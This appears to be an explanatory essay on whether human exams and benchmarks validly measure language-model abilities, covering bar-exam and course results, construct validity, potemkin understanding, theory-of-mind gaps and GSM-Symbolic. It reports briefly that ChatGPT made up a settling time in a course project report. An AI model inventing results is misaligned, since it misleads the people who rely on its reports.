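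The essay score is also less certain than the multiple-choice score. Official graders use a detailed rubric and practise on 30 sample essays until they agree. GPT-4's graders were lawyers who compared its essays with good answers published by Maryland, without knowing what marks those answers had received. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6 percent correct against the original 75.7. But when he simply asked GPT-4 to answer each question, it got 70.9 percent, and when he added worked examples and detailed instructions, it got 79.5 percent. Those two scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates, and it is hard to say which percentile is GPT-4's own.

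### University courses

In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. They asked each question in eight ways, and the most common answer was right 65.8 percent of the time. At least one of the eight answers was right for 85.1 percent of questions, so a student who could recognise a correct answer would have done better by choosing among them.

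Whether GPT-4 passes depends heavily on the pass mark. It passed the multiple-choice questions of 89 percent of the courses when the pass mark was 50 percent, but only 38 percent when it was 70 percent. The study also left out projects and used GPT-4 itself to grade the open questions, and GPT-4 graded slightly more generously than the teaching staff.

Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025), in *The Lazy Student's Dream*, had the free version of ChatGPT take a whole third-year course on aerospace control systems at the University of Illinois in autumn 2024. The course had about 115 pieces of work, including projects. They pasted in the questions and handed in what came back.

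| Part of the course | ChatGPT | Class average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 82.24% | 84.99% |

Both totals earn a B, but the class did about as well on projects as on exams, while ChatGPT scored 25 points lower on projects than on exams. The projects required students to program a controller, test it and write a report. ChatGPT's code mostly worked but handled errors badly, and in one report ChatGPT made up a settling time of 2.3 seconds. Someone who saw only the B would have expected ChatGPT's projects to be as good as an ordinary B student's.

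The total comes from the most favourable setup, in which ChatGPT also received the relevant lecture notes and follow-up prompts. On the homework, it could revise its answers after the software marked them wrong, much as Benny did with his answer key. But these aids helped only a little. On the midterms, ChatGPT scored 86.7 percent from the typed questions alone and 89.8 percent with all the available help.

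Results from this period varied widely. In *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024), ChatGPT earned 60.6 percent, a D, in one engineering course and between 24 and 33.3 percent on the exams of another. These models all predate GPT-5 Thinking, which did so well on Kortemeyer's physics finals.

### Humanity's Last Exam

As models approached full marks on ordinary exams, researchers wrote harder ones. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist questions from many disciplines that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. In the paper that introduced it, Phan and colleagues reported that the best model scored 8 percent. The score was low partly because they had rejected questions that leading models could already answer.

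Scores then rose quickly. Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent when it could search the web and run code, according to a summary of the company's tests that is also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Not all of these figures are comparable. Tools raised Mythos Preview's score by eight points. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, scored 53 percent in independent testing even though it refused 9 percent of the questions, so its score partly reflects what Anthropic allowed it to answer. But these differences are far too small to explain the rise from 8 percent to 56.8 percent without tools.

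Unlike the bar exam, Humanity's Last Exam has no human candidates. No student studies all of its subjects, so there is no class average or percentile. Companies still like to describe scores on such tests in human terms such as "PhD-level". The scores support a narrower claim, for example that Mythos Preview, with tools, could answer nearly two-thirds of a set of very hard questions with short, checkable answers.

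### Construct validity, step by step

A lecturer who sets a control-systems exam wants to know whether the student can do control engineering. Psychologists have worked since the 1950s on how to justify that step from a score to an ability, and Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, adapts one of their methods to language models. A nomological network is a theory of how an ability relates to other abilities and to particular tasks. The method has four steps, which the control course can illustrate:

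1. **Describe the ability.** Control engineering includes deriving equations, choosing a controller and writing the code for it. A student who is good at it should also tend to be good at mathematics, but needn't be good at history.
2. **Write a test for each task and check it.** The questions should cover the task fairly. Two independent tests of the same task should agree. If the score is supposed to predict something outside the test, such as work on a real aircraft, someone has to check that it does.
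3. **Compare the scores with the theory.** Scores should rise and fall together where the theory says the abilities are related, and not where it says they are separate.
4. **Deal with any conflict.** Either a test is bad or the theory is wrong.

The first two steps are less trivial than they look. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A plain average therefore gives law almost six times as much weight as chemistry, though nobody has argued that law is a better sign of general intelligence.

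ChatGPT's marks raise a problem at the third step. They were five points above the class average on exams and 17 below it on projects, which is odd if both measure control engineering. Perhaps the exams test too little of what the projects require. Or perhaps students develop exam and project skills together through the same course, while a model can have one without the other. Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually suspect the test first, because people who write tests for models have only begun to check them in this way.

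Freiesleben's paper offers no new data, and its starting point is open to dispute. To keep the ordinary meaning of "reasoning", he recommends starting with the established theory of human abilities, in which reasoning goes together with working memory. Some studies suggest that language models reason very well but have poor working memory. Under his method, this is a conflict that must be resolved, but it may simply be how these systems are.

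Freiesleben chose this method over two others. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Showing this for an AI model would require knowing what goes on inside it, and Freiesleben thinks researchers have so far explained only fairly narrow behaviour that way. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence justifies each particular use of a score. That question seems more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, but Freiesleben objects that it leaves unclear what "reasoning" means.

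### Why the evidence has to be collected again

For people, the evidence that exam scores predict later performance comes from follow-up studies. Researchers compare applicants' admission test scores with their university grades a year or more later. For tests such as the SAT, the correlation is moderate, which is enough to be useful. The evidence is weaker for some other exams. Martínez notes that the bar exam covers general law rather than the law of any one state, and that practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions in their work.

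Such a correlation holds for the people in the study because whatever helped them on the test, such as years of reading or a habit of checking their work, also helps them later. A model may have got the same score in some other way, and researchers have identified several.

Breadth of recall is one reason an exam score may show less about a model than about a student. Candidates take the bar exam without books, but GPT-4 had a huge amount of text distilled into its weights, so Martínez says that it in effect took the exam "open-book". A student who knows an obscure rule of property law has probably studied property law, whereas a model may know it only because the rule appeared in its training data. GPT-4 did much better on multiple-choice questions than on essays, which fits this explanation, though the essay marks are too uncertain to prove it. Such recall is still useful to a lawyer, but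 in a model it is less reliable evidence of the other things that a well-read lawyer can do.

Contamination is a more specific problem. Developers collect training text from the web, where people post past papers, answer keys and discussions of particular questions. A model that has been trained on a question may repeat the answer, like Koretz's job applicants. A model with web access can also look the answer up during the test. For the Humanity's Last Exam results with tools, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, used another model to check the transcripts for signs of copied answers, and marked confirmed cases wrong. These steps don't address answers the model learned in training. The surest protection is to write new questions, which is expensive and must be repeated for later models.

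Scores can also rise because a test has become a target. A school judged on one exam will teach to it, and AI developers compete on a few well-known benchmarks. They can train a model on thousands of similar questions without ever using the real ones, and they can choose which results to publish. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites evidence that selective reporting distorted a popular public ranking of chatbots. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam comes from such efforts. They can't account for all of it, because models have also improved at work with no answer key. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before its release in November.

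Models also differ from people in which abilities go together. An examiner who sees a candidate solve a hard problem assumes that the candidate can count. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on single attempts, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently on groups of four related questions. Much of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four independent questions all right only 89 percent of the time. It is more surprising that the models missed any questions this easy. Across the tests, 73 percent of the wrong answers were to visual questions.

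### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues conclude from such differences that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI, a recommendation they put in the title of the 2026 version of their paper. They compare giving human tests to AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the arm has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

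Their main requirement is measurement invariance, meaning that a test works the same way in different groups. If *X* is the score, *ξ* the trait that the test is supposed to measure and *g* the group, then the requirement is

F(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = F(*X* | *ξ* = *y*),

where F is the distribution of scores. In words, two test takers with the same amount of the trait must have the same chance of every score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a student and a model understand control theory equally well, but the model also remembers thousands of worked solutions. The model will probably score higher, so the exam fails the requirement. (Keystone sets depend on a similar assumption, that a model's misunderstandings resemble a person's.)

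One study found that a personality questionnaire item measured open-mindedness much less well in GPT-4 than in people. The item asks people how far they agree that they are "inventive" and find "clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the answers had a correlation of 0.60 with the open-mindedness factor, so open-mindedness explained 0.60², or 36 percent, of the differences between answers. When GPT-4 was given the questionnaire 100 times, the correlation was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6 percent.

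This is a good reason not to describe GPT-4's personality with that questionnaire, but it is much less informative about exams. The 100 sets of answers all came from one model and differed largely at random, so it would be surprising if they followed the pattern of differences among the 470 people. Exam questions also have correct answers, unlike a question about being inventive, so a model's solution to a control problem can be correct whether or not the model has the trait that the exam measures in students. The argument is therefore strongest against claims that a model has some human quality and weaker against predictions about similar problems. It is no objection to a plain report of which problems the model solved.

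Human tests also have practical advantages, since they already exist, experts have checked the questions, and readers have some idea of how hard they are. Sühr and colleagues don't want researchers to give up benchmarks, and they accept that benchmarks are good for ranking models and have driven progress in the field. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. But this stability depends on the models having learned from the same data, so it doesn't support ranking a model among students.

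### Scores that rise together

Defenders of testing reply more generally that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Any one exam may be contaminated or badly designed, but this pattern would be hard to explain if the scores were meaningless. Kearns reviews the evidence. In a study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, and a single factor explained about two-thirds of the differences in scores. They called this factor "artificial general ability", after the general factor in human intelligence tests. Ruan and colleagues used seven test scores from each of 77 models to forecast results on more complex tasks. Their forecasts were more accurate than those based on the size of the models or the computation used to train them.

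Kearns ran a similar analysis on 4,395 models and 19 sets of puzzles, and also found one dominant factor, which explained 72 percent of the variation that the tests shared. But models with more weights scored higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that it mostly reflects size. Similarly, if children aged 5 to 15 were tested on reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball, their scores would rise together because older children tend to do better at all three. This wouldn't show that reading and throwing depend on the same ability. When Kearns accounted for size separately, the dominant factor split into three, roughly for simple counting and parsing, for judgements of meaning, and for keeping track of several steps.

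This weakens the claim that the tests have found a general intelligence, but it doesn't make the scores meaningless, since older children really can do more. Kearns's results partly support the defenders, because they show that a model's scores on some tests help predict its scores on others. Forecasts for a set of puzzles that Kearns had held back had an average squared error of 3.56 when based on size alone, 1.47 with Ruan's method and 1.16 with Kearns's. The difference between the last two isn't statistically significant, but both are far better than size alone.

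Exam scores are a less clear guide to useful work, because Kearns predicted performance on another set of puzzles. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. The index puts both models near the top, as the defenders would expect, but a company choosing between them to write software would have done better to ignore the overall score.

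Epoch has also tried models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. A record score on the index was therefore not enough for these jobs, but this doesn't refute the defenders, because the models with higher scores may still have done better work. An employer has to judge a graduate partly by exam results, because trying out every applicant would take months, but can often try a model on the actual task the same afternoon.

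## Tests that compare explaining a concept with using it

A teacher who isn't sure what a good mark means can ask the student to explain a concept and then use it. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) gave language models this kind of test in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to supply the last word of the third line in a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" and "soft" rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they don't.

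When a model explains a concept correctly but then fails to use it, "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls the failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were elaborate façades with nothing behind them. The paper argues that no person would give that combination of answers, so exams written for people may not show whether a model understands a subject.

### Why exams depend on predictable mistakes

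Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a rule for sorting texts. Let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to the concept, such as short poems that might be haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives 1 for the texts it accepts and 0 for the rest. The correct interpretation is *f∗*. The set *F_h* contains every interpretation people have, right or wrong, and *F_l* contains every interpretation a language model could have.

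A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of texts such that if *f* is in *F_h* and *f*(*x*) = *f∗*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f∗*. In other words, any person who gets all of *S* right has understood the concept.

Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Person A thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and person B accepts any three lines with 17 syllables in total.

| Syllables in each line | Correct rule | Person A | Person B | Imaginary model |
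| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-7-5 | haiku | not a haiku | haiku | haiku |
| 6-5-6 | not a haiku | not a haiku | haiku | not a haiku |
| 5-7-6 | not a haiku | not a haiku | not a haiku | haiku |

A would get the 5-7-5 poem wrong and B would get the 6-5-6 poem wrong, so those two poems form a keystone set. The imaginary model gets both right, but it also accepts 5-7-6 poems. The 5-7-6 poem is therefore a potemkin, and neither A nor B would have got it wrong.

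If *F_l* = *F_h*, models misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do, so a model that gets all of *S* right must have the correct interpretation, and the exam is valid for models too. The exam is also valid under a weaker condition, that no wrong interpretation in *F_l* gets all of *S* right. But a single potemkin shows that *S* is not a valid test of understanding for models. A model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95 percent on others of the same kind, but potemkins undermine the inference from that score to other uses of the concept.

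This framework does not account for slips, so it treats someone who knows the rule but miscounts a syllable as having a wrong interpretation. It also assumes that each test taker has one interpretation, whereas a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. By itself, a wrong answer after a correct definition is therefore weak evidence of misunderstanding. We also need to know how often people who understand the concept make the same mistake.

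### Seven models and 32 concepts

The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They chose 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model first defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 percent of the 224 definitions correct. A correct definition counted as passing the keystone. The model then had three kinds of task:

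- **Classify:** decide whether an example is a true instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme, or near rhyme.
- **Generate:** write an instance that meets certain constraints, such as one about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- **Edit:** complete or change an example so that it becomes an instance of the concept, or stops being one.

The potemkin rate is based on the share of these tasks that a model got wrong when it had defined the concept correctly. Overall it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version gives 0.44 for classifying, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

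The models misclassified 27.5 percent of the examples, not 55 percent. Someone who guessed would be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to give a guesser a score of 1. They didn't double the other two figures because guessing wouldn't succeed half the time on a task such as writing a sonnet.

Only the classification figure was doubled. Mancoridis and colleagues' rule applies only to tasks with a chance accuracy of 50 percent, and they describe the doubling only for classification. Some readers have halved all three figures, which wrongly puts generating and editing at 20 percent. GPT-4o's game-theory results confirm that the rate for generating was not doubled. It wrote one example for each of the nine concepts and had a potemkin rate of 0.78, which is seven out of nine. If that rate had been doubled, GPT-4o would have got three and a half examples wrong.

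Averaging the seven models' results within each domain gives these plain error rates:

| Domain | Classify | Generate | Edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models did worst at generating examples in game theory, where Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash failed on all nine concepts. Some of these tasks were hard for reasons beyond the concept. For example, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. A model had to fill a three-by-three table of payoffs so that it had exactly the required number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. An economics student who understood the idea could still get this wrong at the first attempt. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 editing answers, so the overall editing rate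 mostly reflects that subject.

The classification errors for psychological biases are doubtful for a different reason. The models had to say whether people who posted on the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" showed a particular bias. Three psychologists labelled each case by majority vote, so a model could be marked wrong for giving the same answer as a psychologist who was outvoted. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41 percent of these cases but only 9 percent of the examples from game theory, where the answers follow from the payoffs.

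Even so, the literary results are hard to dismiss. Models that could define a technique misclassified more than a quarter of the test cases, half of which used the technique and half of which did not.

### Models that grade their own answers

A model might fail these tasks because its idea of a concept is stable but wrong, or because it has no settled idea. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether each of its examples was an instance of the concept. Their incoherence score is the share of mismatches, again doubled.

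They also devised a more general test that needs no human graders. If the model correctly answers a question from the MMLU benchmark, it writes five related questions, answers them, and then grades its own answers in a separate query. The model also writes versions of its answers that contain a subtle error, which it should reject, because otherwise a grader that approved everything would look consistent. They count every unexpected verdict as a potemkin. Overall, 31 percent of the verdicts were unexpected, which corresponds to a potemkin rate of 0.62.

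| Model | Mismatches with its own examples | Unexpected verdicts on its own answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 1.5% | 33% |

Two of the reasoning models almost always agreed with their own examples, which counts against a general claim that models have no settled idea of the concepts they define. Writing out the steps can't fully explain this consistency, because o1-mini, which writes them out too, had more mismatches than three of the models that don't. Consistency also doesn't show that an idea is correct. Benny's rules for decimals were wrong but stable, so he might have had a low incoherence score.

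The reasoning models had no such advantage at grading their own answers. One example of what that test measures comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which correctly answered that two people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a related question, in which someone at a family reunion says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answered that the two people would be third cousins, but marked this answer wrong when grading it.

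My father's grandfather is my great-grandfather, and your mother's grandfather is yours. They were brothers, so their parents are great-great-grandparents to both of us. First cousins share grandparents, second cousins share great-grandparents, and third cousins share great-great-grandparents. We are therefore third cousins, so the grader was wrong to reject the answer.

Mancoridis and colleagues count this as a potemkin whether the model's answer or its judgement of that answer was wrong, because a model that understood cousins would have got both right. This is a reasonable test of understanding, but the 31 percent is not the rate at which the models answer questions wrongly, since a person who asked this question would have received the right answer.

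They call the figure a lower bound, because a grader sometimes approves a wrong answer by mistake, which the test does not detect. But other features of the test raise the figure. The grader had instructions to accept an answer only if the reasoning was completely correct, so it might reject a right answer over a loose explanation. A model that overlooks an error designed to be subtle may be bad at spotting errors rather than confused about the concept. The test gives good evidence that these models judged answers unreliably, but it is uncertain how much of this came from misunderstanding.

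### Whether people have the same gap

Mancoridis and colleagues' argument depends on how *F_l* differs from *F_h*, but they didn't measure *F_h* or give their tasks to a comparison group of people. Instead they offer examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. GPT-4o, for instance, stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. It then gave an impossible length for the third side of a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2, although anything between 5 and 9 would have worked. Each example is persuasive, but the researchers selected them, so they can't show how people would do on the rest of the tasks, such as the payoff tables.

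Mancoridis and colleagues formally define a keystone as a test that people who misunderstand a concept can't pass. Asking for a definition is also a doubtful keystone, because a student may have memorised the answer without understanding it.

The paper addresses this objection with a simulation that used stricter keystones. A model had to define the concept and also classify up to four examples correctly. It was then counted as understanding the concept if it got ten more questions right. The average score for understanding was 0.19 with the definition alone and 0.40 with four examples added. The paper describes this gain as modest, though the score doubled. Requiring ten right answers out of ten is also a severe standard. If the answers were independent, a model that was right about 85 percent of the time would score 0.19, and one that was right about 91 percent of the time would score 0.40.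 The simulation shows that using a concept correctly a few times doesn't guarantee reliable use, but the same might be true of students.

The lack of a human comparison matters most for the claim that the models' understanding is unlike a student's. Someone who wants a model to check contracts or mark essays needs that comparison less, because it is enough for them to know that these models often misapplied concepts they had just defined.

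Reid and Vempala did compare models with students, using their scale for understanding algorithms. The two highest levels each have a branch for language and a branch for mathematics, which roughly separates explaining from using:

| Level | Language | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Explain the algorithm to a particular audience | Give an input that makes the algorithm behave in a stated way |
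| 5 | Explain what a change to the algorithm or its input would do | Decide whether a claim about such a change is true, and give a counterexample if it is false |

One claim at level 5 is that doubling the larger of two numbers always makes Euclid's algorithm take more divisions. This is false because 3 and 2 take two divisions, but 6 and 2 take one.

They surveyed 34 students of algorithms and analysed the answers of 23 who said they understood the algorithm and had finished at least half of the questions. Some students answered questions about Euclid's algorithm, and the others answered questions about the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which finds how much can flow through a network, such as a system of pipes, by repeatedly finding a route with spare capacity. Average scores fell at every step from level 1 to level 5, and doctoral students did better than undergraduates on the top two levels.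 This is some evidence that the scale measures depth of understanding in people.

GPT-4 scored about as well as the doctoral students overall, but the students scored higher at level 5. GPT-4 was better at writing code than at working through an example by hand, while the reverse was true of the students. On Ford-Fulkerson, all three GPT models did better on the language questions than on the mathematical ones, but the students did not.

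Reid and Vempala asked students and GPT models for a network on which the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm would send flow along exactly six routes before stopping. An easy answer is to draw six separate paths from the start to the finish. Six of the nine students who got this question did that, and the other three didn't attempt it. No GPT model produced a working network in any trial. The models could explain the algorithm well, so their failure is much like a potemkin, and the students' answers provide a human comparison.

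Some explanations also contained errors that a quick reader would miss. GPT-4 wrote that each Fibonacci number is "relatively close to the sum" of the two before it, when it is exactly the sum. GPT-3.5 offered a counterexample to a true statement about divisors, calculated that both sides equalled 2, and concluded that they were different.

This is better evidence than the potemkin rates that models differ from students, but the groups were small. Reid and Vempala warn that tiredness may have lowered the students' scores, and they don't conclude that GPT-4 understood the algorithms better than undergraduates. The newest model they tested was GPT-4o, which came before reasoning models.

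### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

Psychologists make a similar distinction in research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. Someone may recognise what another person believes (explicit theory of mind) yet fail to use this to predict what that person will do (applied theory of mind). *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on both with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles in a supermarket contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.

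Most leading models got more than 95 percent of the first questions right. On the second, accuracy fell by at least 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several others, as well as for GPT-5, which Gu and colleagues added later. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did best with 84.1 percent. Some older models scored far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-3.5 scored 7.6 percent, so it must have been choosing systematically, usually predicting what someone who knew about the mould would do.

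These results are easier to interpret than the potemkin rates. All three questions concern the same story and have two possible answers, so the second task lacks the unrelated difficulty of filling in a payoff table. Gu and colleagues also report that people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than models did.

In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, examined whether the gap appears on other tests. They define it as accuracy on explicit questions minus accuracy on applied ones, and measured it for three small models on SimpleToM and two other benchmarks. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

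| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleToM | 21.0 | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| OpenToM | 8.5 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| DynToM | −7.3 | 13.7 | 4.9 |

A negative number means that the model did better on the applied questions. This happened twice, but neither result shows that a model uses beliefs better than it recognises them. On OpenToM, GPT-oss-20B did equally badly on both kinds of question, with about 35 percent right on each. The two kinds also test rather different things. In one OpenToM story, Amir watches Diego move a scarf out of a basket. The explicit question asks how Amir feels about this, and the applied question asks how full the basket is now, from Amir's point of view. On DynToM, which follows characters through five scenes, Qwen got 30.5 percent of the explicit questions right and 37.8 percent of the applied ones.

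Even on SimpleToM, an average can hide large differences. GPT-oss-20B was 69.6 percent accurate at predicting what people would do but only 3.1 percent accurate at judging whether their behaviour was reasonable. It nearly always called a choice like Mary's unreasonable, although it had correctly identified in every case that the person didn't know what was wrong.

The researchers considered two explanations. The model may lack the ability to get from a belief to an action, or it may have the ability but fail to use it without help. In one of their tests, they put the model's own answer to the first question in its context as a reminder before asking the second. Llama's accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 28.9 to 63.2 percent. A teacher who asks "But does Mary know about the mould?" gives a student the same kind of help. If the student then answers correctly, the teacher will probably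 conclude that the student understood the parts but hadn't connected them.

The help improved Llama's judgements of behaviour much less, from 26.2 to only 34.0 percent. Showing Llama a solved example raised its predictions to 66.0 percent but lowered its judgements to 14.0 percent. So some of the gap reflected unused ability, but Saxena and colleagues leave open how much was a real limit.

We can probably infer little about leading models from these numbers. Saxena and colleagues note that they tested only models with 7 to 20 billion weights. The software also picked whichever listed answer the model rated most probable, so even GPT-oss-20B, a reasoning model, didn't write out any steps first.

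### Models since 2025

Nobody seems to have repeated the potemkin tests on models from 2026. The rates of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.40 describe seven older models and may not hold for current ones. Much stronger models would probably make fewer of these errors, but it is unknown how many they would still make, or whether they would make them in the same places.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn reported that reasoning models such as GPT-5 coped better than other models with changes in how a question was worded. They scored the models' reasoning as well as their answers, so a lucky guess earned little credit. They attribute the improvement to finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds. This fits with the reminder's success, since a model that writes out its steps can remind itself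 that Mary doesn't know about the mould.

Some recent models still struggle to use a concept reliably. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested them on puzzles about concepts such as "above and below", in which a model has to infer a rule and apply it to ten test queries. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the models, solved at least one query on 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten on only 23 percent. This contrast exaggerates the model's unreliability, because it compares a very easy standard with a very strict one. The model got 63 percent of all the queries right. With a 63 percent chance on every query, it would have solved all ten on only about 1 percent of puzzles, so it must have grasped some rules dependably and others poorly. The models didn't have to explain anything, however, so the results can't show a gap between explaining a concept and using it.

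A model can also fail to apply an idea for reasons that have little to do with understanding it. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) had AI agents work out rules in the game Minecraft and use them to build circuits. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded 26 percent of the time. Hints about what to look for, such as how quickly a signal fades, roughly doubled every model's success rate. Many of the remaining failures involved spatial reasoning (an agent that knows how quickly a signal fades may still install a repeater backwards), writing code or keeping track of a long task.

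## Tests that change familiar problems

When a trainee teacher gave one side of a field in centimetres and the other in yards, the mixed units revealed that the class was applying a rule without understanding it. Researchers test language models similarly, by altering problems that a model can solve. A model that has grasped the principle should still solve the problem when the names or numbers change or an irrelevant detail is added, while one that has memorised the answer or a fixed routine may fail.

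### One problem, three changes

Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. He then has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. An examiner could change the problem in these ways:

| Change | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He picks 31 on Friday and 46 on Saturday | 139 | 190 |
| Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average | 190 | 185 |
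| He sells all his kiwis on Saturday night | 88 | 190 |

A solver who has memorised the answer, 190, fails when the numbers change. One who turns every number into a calculation can handle new numbers but wrongly subtracts the five small kiwis. One who recognises a familiar type of problem, adding up three days, may ignore the small kiwis but miss a change that leaves Oliver with only Sunday's fruit.

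### GSM-Symbolic

The small kiwis come from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Apple. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in the blanks 50 times to make 50 new versions of the test. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and others with an irrelevant clause. They tested 25 models, showing them eight worked examples before each question.

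These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models. The first three are small open models from Microsoft, Google and Meta, and the others are from OpenAI.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
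| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

22 of the 25 models did worse on problems with new names and numbers than on the originals, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data" rather than reason logically.

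The extra conditions are weak evidence for this, because they make a question harder for anyone. In one example, the price of a phone call falls after 10 minutes. The harder version adds a second price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills.

The results with irrelevant clauses are much better evidence. Models often subtracted the small kiwis and answered 185. When a question asked what Liam should pay for stationery now and mentioned that prices were 10 percent lower last year, even o1-preview took 10 percent off the current prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Most models still did badly when they were shown eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause.

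Mirzadeh and colleagues also thought that the models' scores varied too much between versions of the test. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and the researchers wrote that they wouldn't expect such variation from a pupil who understood the mathematics. But they didn't test any pupils, and chance alone produces a lot of variation. If a pupil got 79 percent of such questions right and slipped at random, scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with 3 for Gemma2-9B.

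### Whether the drop was real

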